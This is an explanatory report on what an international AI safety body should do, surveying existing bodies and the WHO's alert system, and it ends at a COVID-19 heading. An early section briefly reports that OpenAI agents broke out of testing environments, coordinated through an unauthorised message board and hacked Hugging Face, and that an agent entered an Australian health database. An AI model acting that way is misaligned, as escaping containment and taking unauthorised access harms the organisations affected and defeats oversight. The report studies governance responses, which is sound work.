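# Core functions of an international AI safety body: research, standards, information and threat management

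## International bodies that already work on AI safety

An international AI safety body is an organisation through which states jointly study and try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Several networks, panels and conferences, most begun since 2023, each do part of this work, but no single organisation is responsible for all of it. Governments still disagree about what form the cooperation should take. Whoever drafts a mandate (the tasks and powers that states formally give an international body) needs to know what the existing bodies do and what each leaves uncovered.

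### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within a year as more capable ones are released. Frontier models write software, work through scientific problems and, when set up as agents, carry out long sequences of actions on computers with little supervision.

Few companies and laboratories (the developers) train such models. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that six American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Most of their nearest rivals are Chinese. The state whose law governs a developer is its host state, in practice mostly the United States or China. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the capacity to weaponise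 AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

An AI failure can hurt people anywhere. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. In September Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, describes both events. In the second, a product of a company under American law caused a problem for a government with no authority over that company. The UN's scientific panel on AI drew a similar but more cautious lesson from the Hugging Face case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of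 Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), saying that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries.

Countries differ greatly in how well they could respond to an incident. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Counting teams is a crude measure because they vary in size, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of more than eighty to one. Many countries also lack the means to test a model that someone else has built.

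### Functions, powers and institutions

Proposals for an AI body tend not to distinguish between functions, powers and institutions. A function is a task, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. A power is the authority to compel others to do something, such as hand over a model for testing. An institution is the organisation that holds the functions and any powers.

Britain's AI Security Institute has had a clear and constant task, evaluating AI models, but its access to them has depended on the US government. Evaluation means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold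 their models until American authorities judged them secure. The administration reversed the policy in October, after British lobbying. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about permanence.

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but it has no standing task in AI safety. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not drift toward global governance. The Council is the one UN body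 with strong powers, but the United States and China, the two main host states for frontier AI, can each veto its resolutions.

Drafters therefore have to decide which functions the body should have before they argue about its powers. A core function is a task the body must always perform because no single state or company can do it adequately. A supportive function, such as training or funding, helps particular countries and could shrink as they build their own capacity. There are four main candidates for core functions.

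- Research and scientific assessment. An assessment is a review by appointed experts of what is known, without new policy demands.
- Safety standards and verification, where verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a claim or commitment is true.
- Information exchange, which covers test results, incidents (an AI system caused harm or broke its limits) and near misses (it almost did).
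- Threat management: detecting a danger that crosses borders, raising an alarm, coordinating the response and reviewing it afterwards.

### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a national public body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its official name. The British and American institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. On 21 November 2024, the institutes and equivalent offices of ten members launched a network in San Francisco. The members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

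The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members would study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems and share the most relevant results. They would work towards common best practices for testing, which might include joint exercises and sharing results from national evaluations. Their guidance would cover shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting tests, and they would share information and tools with countries outside the network.

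The wording of the four commitments is very soft. Each begins with a plan or a hope and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The founders called the network a forum, and their statement is a declaration among agencies, not a treaty. It provides for no secretariat, budget or voting rule, and it does not require developers to hand over models or institutes to share results.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a refocus that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change also narrowed the network's stated purpose from reducing harm to measuring well. The American institute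 is part of the standards agency NIST (2026), which promised in February to keep advocating for American interests in the network's discussions. That is normal for a government office, but it is a reason not to treat the network as neutral.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance. The guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable between evaluators, draw out a model's full ability, and decide what to log during testing. Two laboratories that follow it should get comparable results. It does not specify how dangerous a result must be to require action.

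### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the UN's two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial ones. The current members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their term runs from 12 February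 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington information centre. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel's members synthesise existing research in one report a year and write shorter thematic briefs as they see fit. The preliminary report came out in July 2026 and the first brief in September. The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so the Panel may explain what a risk is and how strong the evidence looks, but must leave the choice of remedy to governments. The resolution does not entitle the Panel to test models or see developers' internal data. The Panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must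 make public. The Assembly invited companies, among others, to contribute, so a drafter who cares about independence might want a different arrangement.

The Global Dialogue is the Panel's political counterpart. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. They hear the Panel's report and discuss seven topics. The first is safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and others include human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs then write a summary, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no way to make it binding.

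The Dialogue has much broader participation than the institutes' network, which has ten members. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, as reported in Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. However, most of the participating countries have no frontier developer to govern.

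The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, have a harder task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result feeds into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2027, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026). At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The review is therefore the obvious time to propose new tasks for either body, though governments could also use it to take tasks away.

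### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, began working on AI policy before the UN's AI bodies existed. Its AI Principles were the basis for the principles that G20 leaders endorsed in June 2019. The OECD Principles are part of an OECD Recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding.

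Fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on 15 June 2020 to support responsible AI consistent with human rights and democratic values, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). In July 2024, GPAI merged its work with the OECD's. The OECD counted 44 member countries in the combined partnership, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46.

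A new member must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay EUR 20,000 a year. A Council of ministers sets the direction, and the main working body is a plenary that meets twice a year. That schedule suits comparing national policies, which the OECD does a lot. Its online collection covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, compiled from press reports. The monitor will miss incidents that the press doesn't report, and the OECD cannot require developers to tell it more.

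### The AI summits

The AI summits are a series of meetings with a different host each time and no permanent organisation. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Each host chooses the emphasis, and it has shifted. The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, and the Indian government called its own the AI Impact Summit.

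Summits have been good at starting new efforts. The British summit commissioned an expert review that became the International AI Safety Report, also led by Bengio. At Seoul, governments signed the statement of intent that led to the institutes' network, and developers made voluntary promises called the Frontier Safety Commitments. Summits are weak at following up, because no secretariat remains afterwards to check who kept their promises.

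At one of two special meetings held outside the regular series in November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. The first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. The signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all AI risks alone. They committed to a common framework for evaluation and to early warning systems, but on the reporting of serious incidents they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

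The other meeting, in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, was not meant to produce a negotiated outcome. Guterres used it to ask for a multilateral risk management framework. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wants the framework within a year. Several other proposals were made in 2026, including a call by some 400 scientists for a new body.

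### Which functions the existing bodies cover

In the table below, "covered" means that a body has the task in its mandate and performs it regularly. "Partly" means that it does only part of the task, or does it only when members choose to. A pledge counts as "empty" until someone runs the promised system. This rule is harsh on the Paris signatories, but it is the right one for a drafter who needs to know what would work now.

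The table below shows the position as of December 2026. The Global Dialogue has an empty cell in every row because its job is to give governments a place to talk, which they may well need in order to agree on a mandate for any of the four functions. The bottom row is more worrying. None of the bodies listed, whose memberships range from ten countries to nearly all of them, has the task of raising an alarm, although the United States and China have agreed on a channel between themselves for AI incidents.

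| Function | Institutes' network | UN Panel | Global Dialogue | OECD and GPAI | AI summits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and scientific assessment | Partly (science of testing) | Covered (yearly assessment) | Empty | Partly (policy analysis) | Partly (commissioned a review) | Assessment covered, joint research partly |
| Safety standards and verification | Partly (guidance for testers) | Empty | Empty | Partly (general principles) | Partly (voluntary promises) | Standards partly, verification empty |
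| Incident reports and test results | Partly (results, at members' discretion) | Empty | Empty | Partly (incidents from the press) | Empty (pledges) | Partly |
| Threat management | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty (pledges) | Empty |

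## Choosing which functions need an international body

No existing body is responsible for raising an alarm about a dangerous AI system, but such a gap does not by itself mean that a new body should fill it. Governments leave some tasks undone internationally because national agencies handle them well enough, and others because no powerful state would accept them. The drafter's first job is to sort the possible functions into core, supportive and excluded.

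### Core and supportive functions in public health

The distinction between core and supportive functions comes from public health. In *International collective action in health*, Jamison, Frenk and Knaul (1998) argued that international health organisations would perform better only once there was agreement on their essential functions. In their framework, core functions transcend the sovereignty of any one state. They include promoting international public goods, such as research and development, and controlling harms that cross borders, such as the spread of pathogens. Supportive functions deal with problems inside particular countries, such as when a government cannot yet run a vaccination programme by itself.

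*Global health 2050* (2024) supports shifting international money, as poorer economies grow, from routine support for national health systems to collective work such as research and pandemic preparedness. A drafter can therefore give a supportive function an end date, but it would be a mistake to give one to a core function, because the need for it does not go away.

*Framing health and foreign policy* defines a public good as something that anyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish. A published method for detecting a model's hidden abilities would qualify. Suppose the method would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $30 million, but no country would pay the whole cost alone. Each would rather wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding, so nobody develops the method.

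Spillovers, or externalities, are effects on people who had no part in a decision. A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards collects the revenue but bears only some of the damage if criminals abroad use the model to hack into hospital computers. It has reason to spend something on safeguards, but less than the people at risk would want. Its government may correct for harm to its own citizens but has much less reason to consider harm to foreigners.

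Health aid gives some idea of how much donors neglect collective work. *Japan's development assistance for health* cites estimates that 15.4% of the world's health aid went to global public goods in 2017 and 7.2% to managing cross-border harms. Low shares don't prove undersupply, since some of this work is cheap. The change over time is better evidence, because the share for cross-border harms rose from 5.5% in 2013 to 10.2% in 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, and had fallen again by 2017.

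The free-rider argument applies less fully to AI, because a few countries have very large stakes. If the detection method were worth $12 million to Britain alone, Britain would pay for it whatever other countries did. Similar reasoning probably explains why the British government funds so much model testing. But a country that funds research alone also chooses the research questions and can keep the results to itself.

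### Lists of functions for an AI body

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, drew up an early list that later writers have used heavily. It has eight functions, four concerned with science and technology and four with rules. They grouped the eight into four model institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks.
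- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries carry them out and possibly monitor compliance. Control of inputs, such as chips and data, also falls under this model.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced AI or acquire it from companies, and would give countries access to it.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical safety, with large computing resources and access to developers' models.

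Ho and colleagues also matched the functions to objectives. For safe development and use, only three functions (building consensus, setting standards and supporting their implementation) received a "yes". The other five received a "maybe". Surprisingly, these included safety research, because Ho and colleagues worried that an international project would struggle to get access to models and would pull safety researchers away from the companies building the models. Compliance monitoring received a "yes" under a different objective, managing geopolitical risk. Four of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so a reader might discount their caution about monitoring a little, but their main reason, that states resist intrusive inspections, is a good one.

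The list has an odd omission. None of the eight functions is reporting incidents or responding to an emergency.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. It found few proposals for emergency response and many for enforcement, which often cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear facilities, as the precedent. Writers at the time gave most attention to enforcement, which host states were unlikely to accept, and little to emergency response, for which no institution is yet responsible.

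One proposal in Maas and Villalobos's review comes close to matching the four candidate core functions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggested an agency that would draw up safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, gather and share information about such systems, and give early warning of emergencies. Most of the other proposals were much vaguer, and Maas and Villalobos complained that proposals rarely specified what an institution would need to work.

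In *The potential functions of an international institution for AI safety*, Leone De Castris and Thomas (2024) studied international bodies in neighbouring areas of safety policy and the new British and American AI safety institutes. They derived three domains: technical research and cooperation, safeguards and evaluations, and support for policymaking and governance. They treated the functions as modules and pointed out that a new international body is not the only way to supply them. Even a core function could therefore be left to another organisation. For example, the UN's scientific panel already writes a yearly assessment, so a new body could use that one and spend its money elsewhere.

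All three lists include shared technical work and some way of setting or applying safety standards. Ho and colleagues, like Maas and Villalobos, also include building AI jointly, distributing it and restricting it. The third list has three domains, none of them devoted to those tasks. Only Maas and Villalobos make emergency response a separate category.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Maas and Villalobos used the institutions proposed by Ho and colleagues as examples in five of their seven models. A function can also appear on every list even if national governments could perform it well on their own.

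### Four questions for sorting the candidates

A drafter can ask four questions about each candidate function. The first two come from the economics of public goods and spillovers, and the other two from the practical difficulties of governing AI.

1. Does the harm or benefit cross borders? If it stays inside one country, that country's government should deal with it, perhaps with outside help.
2. Would states or companies undersupply the function? A company will gladly pay for tests that help to sell its model. It has less reason to publish the tests that the model failed.
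3. Does the function need one common answer? Ten competing definitions of a dangerous ability would cause confusion, but ten competing research teams might do better than one.
4. Can the function work without the consent of the host states? The United States and China can each withhold models, data and permission to inspect.

A function is core if the answers to the first two questions are "yes" or close to it. The third question determines how centralised the work should be, and the fourth determines how much of that work the body can promise on its first day. If most of the benefit stays in the country receiving it, the function is supportive. The mandate should exclude tasks that others already perform and tasks that require a host state to give up something it is determined to keep.

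The answers in the table are judgements, and a few could reasonably go the other way.

| Candidate | Crosses borders? | Undersupplied? | Needs one answer? | Works without host states' consent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from public evidence | Core |
| Joint safety research | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Core, spread over many teams |
| Safety standards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly (others can adopt them) | Core |
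| Verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Core, but needs later agreement |
| Exchange of incident reports and test results | Yes | Yes | Yes, a common format | Partly | Core |
| Threat management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Core |
| Help with carrying out standards | Partly | Yes, in poorer countries | No | Yes | Supportive |
| Wider access to AI | Partly | Yes, in poorer countries | No | No | Supportive |
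| Joint development of frontier AI | Yes | No | No | No | Excluded |
| Control of chips | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Excluded |

For incident reports and threat management, "partly" means that the countries affected can act even if a host state does not. Australia could have reported the intrusion into its health database to an international body without asking the US government, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to shut down an agent.

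### The borderline cases

Safety research is only partly a public good. Customers want reliable models, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for reliability. They have less reason to fund work that rivals could copy, or that might show their own products to be dangerous. An international body should concentrate on that kind of research, though not necessarily in one big laboratory. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a UN University working paper, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued that centralising safety research might slow it down and that a small network of coordinated labs would be more adaptable. That seems right, because researchers disagree about which methods will work.

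A network would also make access to models less of an obstacle. Ho and colleagues pointed out that researchers can develop many tests through the same online interface that customers use. Studying a model's inner workings requires the model itself, but an older model, which developers guard less closely, is often enough.

The need for an international body is doubtful for standards in general, because standards bodies, governments and developers already write guidance on AI. But there are few agreed capability thresholds, meaning defined levels of model ability at which agreed duties or consultations begin. Maas and Villalobos report research by von Ingersleben that suggests even rivals can do this kind of work. It found that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to collaborate on ethical ones. An AI safety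 body should probably limit itself to technical standards.

Verification is the hardest case. Anyone can test an openly released model, but checking a closed one requires the developer's cooperation and, as Britain found in 2026, sometimes the American government's permission. Verification still belongs in the core, although a strict reading of the fourth question would exclude it along with chip control. Standards that nobody checks favour developers who ignore them, and each host state has some interest in reliable information about what the other's companies are doing. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

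The IAEA's history suggests how to write such a clause and why to worry about it. States founded the agency in 1957, gave it a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons under a 1968 treaty, and strengthened its verification powers in 1997. An AI body can likewise begin with checks that developers volunteer for and gain stronger ones by later agreement, but it cannot take forty years to do so.

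Difficulty is not the only reason to leave control of chips out of the body's functions. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China for their own strategic purposes. Handing those controls to an international body would mean giving up a national advantage, whereas verification at least offers each side something in return. Control may also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that needed 10,000 chips at first would need about 100 after four years. National export controls do nothing about dangerous development inside the countries that impose them, which is the best argument for international control. That gap calls for a separate treaty between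 the states concerned, because writing chip control into the body's founding mandate could drive away its most important members.

Joint development has a respected precedent in CERN, the European physics laboratory. Hausenloy and Dennis thought the comparison was poor, because CERN's founders pooled their money to do something none of them could do alone, while companies already build frontier AI without such help. Some proposals go further and would give one international facility a monopoly, banning advanced development everywhere else. A monopoly would change the third answer in the table to "yes", since only one facility could operate. It would also require the host states to shut down their own companies' frontier work, and they have not yet signed any agreement close to that.

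Access to AI looks like a supportive function on economic grounds, since most of the benefit goes to the country that gets it. But access may be the reason many countries join. Ho and colleagues suggested offering it to states that accept safety rules, much as nuclear agreements have offered civilian technology in exchange for restraint. They also warned that general-purpose models are hard to share without spreading dangerous abilities, and that poorer countries face obstacles, including in education and infrastructure, that access alone would not remove. A drafter could put access in a separate programme with its own funding, so that disputes over who gets which model would not delay warnings.

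Helping countries carry out standards raises a similar doubt. A country with no incident response team endangers its neighbours as well as itself, so some of the benefit of helping it crosses borders. This help still counts as supportive because the need for it should shrink as countries build their own teams.

### The case for a smaller mandate

Some writers would cut the core list much further. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body that would assess and validate scientific evidence, inspired by the UN's climate panel. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was one of its seven authors. Such a panel would need little from host states, but a new one would add little because the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report now do much of the same work.

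Hausenloy and Dennis argued that any UN institution for AI should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation to others, at least at first. They said the UN lacked the expertise to regulate, because only 2% of its agendas between 1980 and 2015 dealt with science and technology. Its members are also states, not the companies that build the models. The United States would probably want to establish its own regulators and auditors before submitting to international ones. And if the UN tried to regulate before anyone knew how to check compliance, the countries and companies that mattered might stop listening to it.

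They saw value in enforcement through a global framework with strict safety requirements and effective audits, but expected it to take years of building capacity and trust. Their version of norm-building included guidelines for national penalties against companies, mediation of disputes, and advocacy for a halt to the open release of frontier models until the world had agreed on how much risk to take. Developers might object to some of these measures more than to a request for test results.

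Much of this argument applies to the UN but not to international bodies in general. Technical capacity has grown outside the UN since 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) identified cooperation as a core function of the institutes, and their network has since written joint guidance for testers. A new body could rely on the institutes for most technical work, whether or not it belonged to the UN.

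Governments have also worked more on norms than on any other part of the problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The Paris signatories added more in November 2026. Another body devoted to norms might improve the wording, but it would not advance verification or threat management.

Hausenloy and Dennis also framed the choice as one between norms and regulation, but several core functions are neither. Collecting incident reports requires a common form, a secure channel and staff to read the reports. Raising an alarm requires someone with the authority to say publicly that a danger exists. A body can do both without licensing models or punishing companies.

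Two of their objections still apply to the longer list. The UN's civil aviation agency takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, and an AI threshold that took that long would describe models that developers had already replaced. Experts are also scarce. In 2023 Hausenloy and Dennis counted only a few dozen leading specialists in model evaluation. There are certainly more now, but an international body that hired them away from the national institutes would weaken the organisations it depends on. It would do better to borrow staff from the institutes for fixed periods and keep its own permanent team small.

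## How the World Health Organization carries out the same functions

The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency founded in 1948, already combines research, standards, information exchange and threat management, as an AI safety body would. It also does a great deal of supportive work in poorer countries. Its member states meet every year in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote, and they appoint a Director-General to run the secretariat. Someone drafting plans for an AI safety body will probably be most interested in the WHO's alarm system, which relies on laws, laboratories and money that took decades to assemble.

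### A long constitution and a short list

WHO's objective, according to its *Constitution*, is "the attainment by all peoples of the highest possible level of health". Chatham House's *The Role of the World Health Organization in the International System* counts 22 functions, beginning with directing and coordinating international health work. The others include research, disease statistics and standards for medicines, but also housing, mental health and the care of mothers. The founders did not rank them. Almost any request from a member or donor therefore falls within the mandate, and the secretariat has little legal ground to refuse.

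The Constitution limits how the WHO can carry out these functions. The WHO strengthens a country's health services only when the government asks, and sends emergency aid only if the government requests or accepts it. The Assembly can adopt treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which bind nobody. In a few fields, including quarantine, it can also adopt regulations, which bind every member that does not object by a deadline.

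In its work programme for 2006–2015, the WHO reduced its mandate to six core functions:

- leading on critical health matters and joining partnerships
- shaping the research agenda and spreading knowledge
- setting norms and standards, and monitoring their use
- setting out policy options
- giving technical support and building lasting capacity
- monitoring health trends

The list uses "core" more loosely than Jamison and colleagues did, since they would class most technical support as a supportive function. Like Ho and colleagues' list for AI, it has no separate entry for responding to emergencies. The WHO still had that duty under other rules, but its funding was easy to cut. The budget for outbreak and crisis response fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, when Ebola struck West Africa.

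### From a local outbreak to a notification

The International Health Regulations are binding rules for how states report health events to the WHO and how it declares emergencies. The first version, from 1951, covered a short list of diseases, and by the early 1980s only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. The Regulations therefore did not cover SARS, a new disease that spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. In 2005 the Assembly rewrote them to cover any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its cause. The Regulations have 197 parties, a few of which are not WHO members.

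Each party must keep a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Its health authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, using the decision instrument in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Even a single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype always requires notification. For any other event, officials answer four questions to decide whether to notify the WHO.

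1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require notification. Suppose a hospital reports ten cases of severe pneumonia that no test can explain, and two of the patients are nurses. The event is serious and unusual, so the government must notify the WHO even if it doesn't know the cause or whether the illness can cross a border. The threshold is deliberately low because a false alarm at this stage does little harm, and people outside the WHO and the government may not hear about it.

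Article 6, as reproduced in a Council of the EU document, requires the state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information. Because the 24 hours start with the assessment, the ministry can still meet the deadline even if a clinic withholds its suspicions for three weeks.

### Unofficial reports and "verification"

The 2005 rewrite also allowed the WHO to act on reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors' mailing lists and aid workers. States must also pass on evidence of risks outside their own territory, such as when a sick traveller arrives. A government therefore has less control over what the WHO can know. When the WHO receives a report from one of these sources, it asks the state concerned to confirm it, and the state has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it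 has with other governments.

The Regulations call this exchange "verification", a word that a drafter should be careful about copying. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines it as a state providing information to confirm the status of an event on its own territory. WHO staff have no right to enter a country, visit a hospital or take samples without consent. Outside verification of an AI developer's claims would go further than anything in the Regulations.

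### Declaring an emergency

The Director-General alone decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General consults the state where the event is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must seek the view of an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts chosen for that event. The affected state can present its case to the committee but cannot veto the Director-General's decision.

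The committee only advises, and the Director-General decides. In July 2022, more members opposed declaring mpox an emergency than supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway. Leaving the decision to one named official avoids a vote among governments, which could stall for weeks, but it also means that governments that dislike a decision know whom to press.

A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, isolating patients and keeping borders open. The Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice", and they lapse after three months unless renewed. States may impose stricter measures. If these seriously disrupt travel or trade, the state must explain its reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot punish it.

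That freedom weakens the system because it allows other countries to penalise a state for honest reporting. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named omicron, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans may discourage health ministers from reporting the next worrying discovery. Article 6 requires states to report, but the Regulations offer them almost no reward for doing so.

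### Influenza laboratories and the yearly vaccine

The WHO's influenza network, which began in 1952, is the clearest example of its research and standards work. Influenza viruses change so quickly that manufacturers must keep updating the vaccine, and no single country detects enough of the world's viruses to determine which strains to use.

National laboratories in more than 120 countries test patient samples for influenza all year round. They send a selection of viruses to a small group of WHO collaborating centres, including those in London, Melbourne, Tokyo, Beijing and Atlanta. Scientists there sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies produced against the current vaccine strains still recognise them. Experts from the network meet to compare the results in February, for the next northern winter, and in September, for the next southern one. They recommend a strain for each component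 of the vaccine, and laboratories prepare viruses that manufacturers can grow. National regulators make the final decision, and nearly all follow the advice or stay close to it.

The recommendations are not legally binding. Governments and companies follow them because a shared recommendation based on samples from around the world is better than anything they could produce alone. The fixed timetable also helps, because manufacturers need about six months to make the doses and can plan around it.

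The same delay can make the advice wrong. After the meeting in February 2014, one of the main strains drifted away from the recommended version. The following winter, the vaccine reduced the risk of a medical visit for influenza in the United States by only about 19%. The scientists probably chose reasonably on the evidence they had, but they had to choose more than half a year before most people fell ill.

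Sharing also broke down in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu because, it said, foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Countries did not agree on a remedy until 2011. Manufacturers that use the network now pay a combined $28 million a year, a sum originally set at half the network's running costs, and sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic. This gives drafters a working precedent for charging private companies for an international service from which they profit.

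### Ebola in 2014

The WHO published its first notice of Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014. By then the virus had been spreading undetected for about three months. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the epidemic unprecedented at the end of March and out of control in June. The Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first notice, when there were 1,711 reported cases and 932 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

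In July 2015 an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. It found that the WHO lacked the capacity and organisational culture for a full emergency response. Field staff had sent warnings, but these either didn't reach senior leaders or didn't persuade them to act. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies.

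The WHO replied that it had sent experts and supplies from March onwards and did not need a declaration to respond. In April, staff also had some reason to expect a small outbreak, because no earlier Ebola outbreak had exceeded 425 reported cases. That was a poor excuse by July, when the virus had been in three capital cities for weeks.

The panel asked for changes to the WHO's funding and organisation as well as to its alert system. The WHO set up a contingency fund in 2015 and a single emergencies programme in 2016. The panel also wanted an intermediate level of alert, so that the Director-General could warn the world without declaring a full emergency, but states did not accept this.

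### COVID-19

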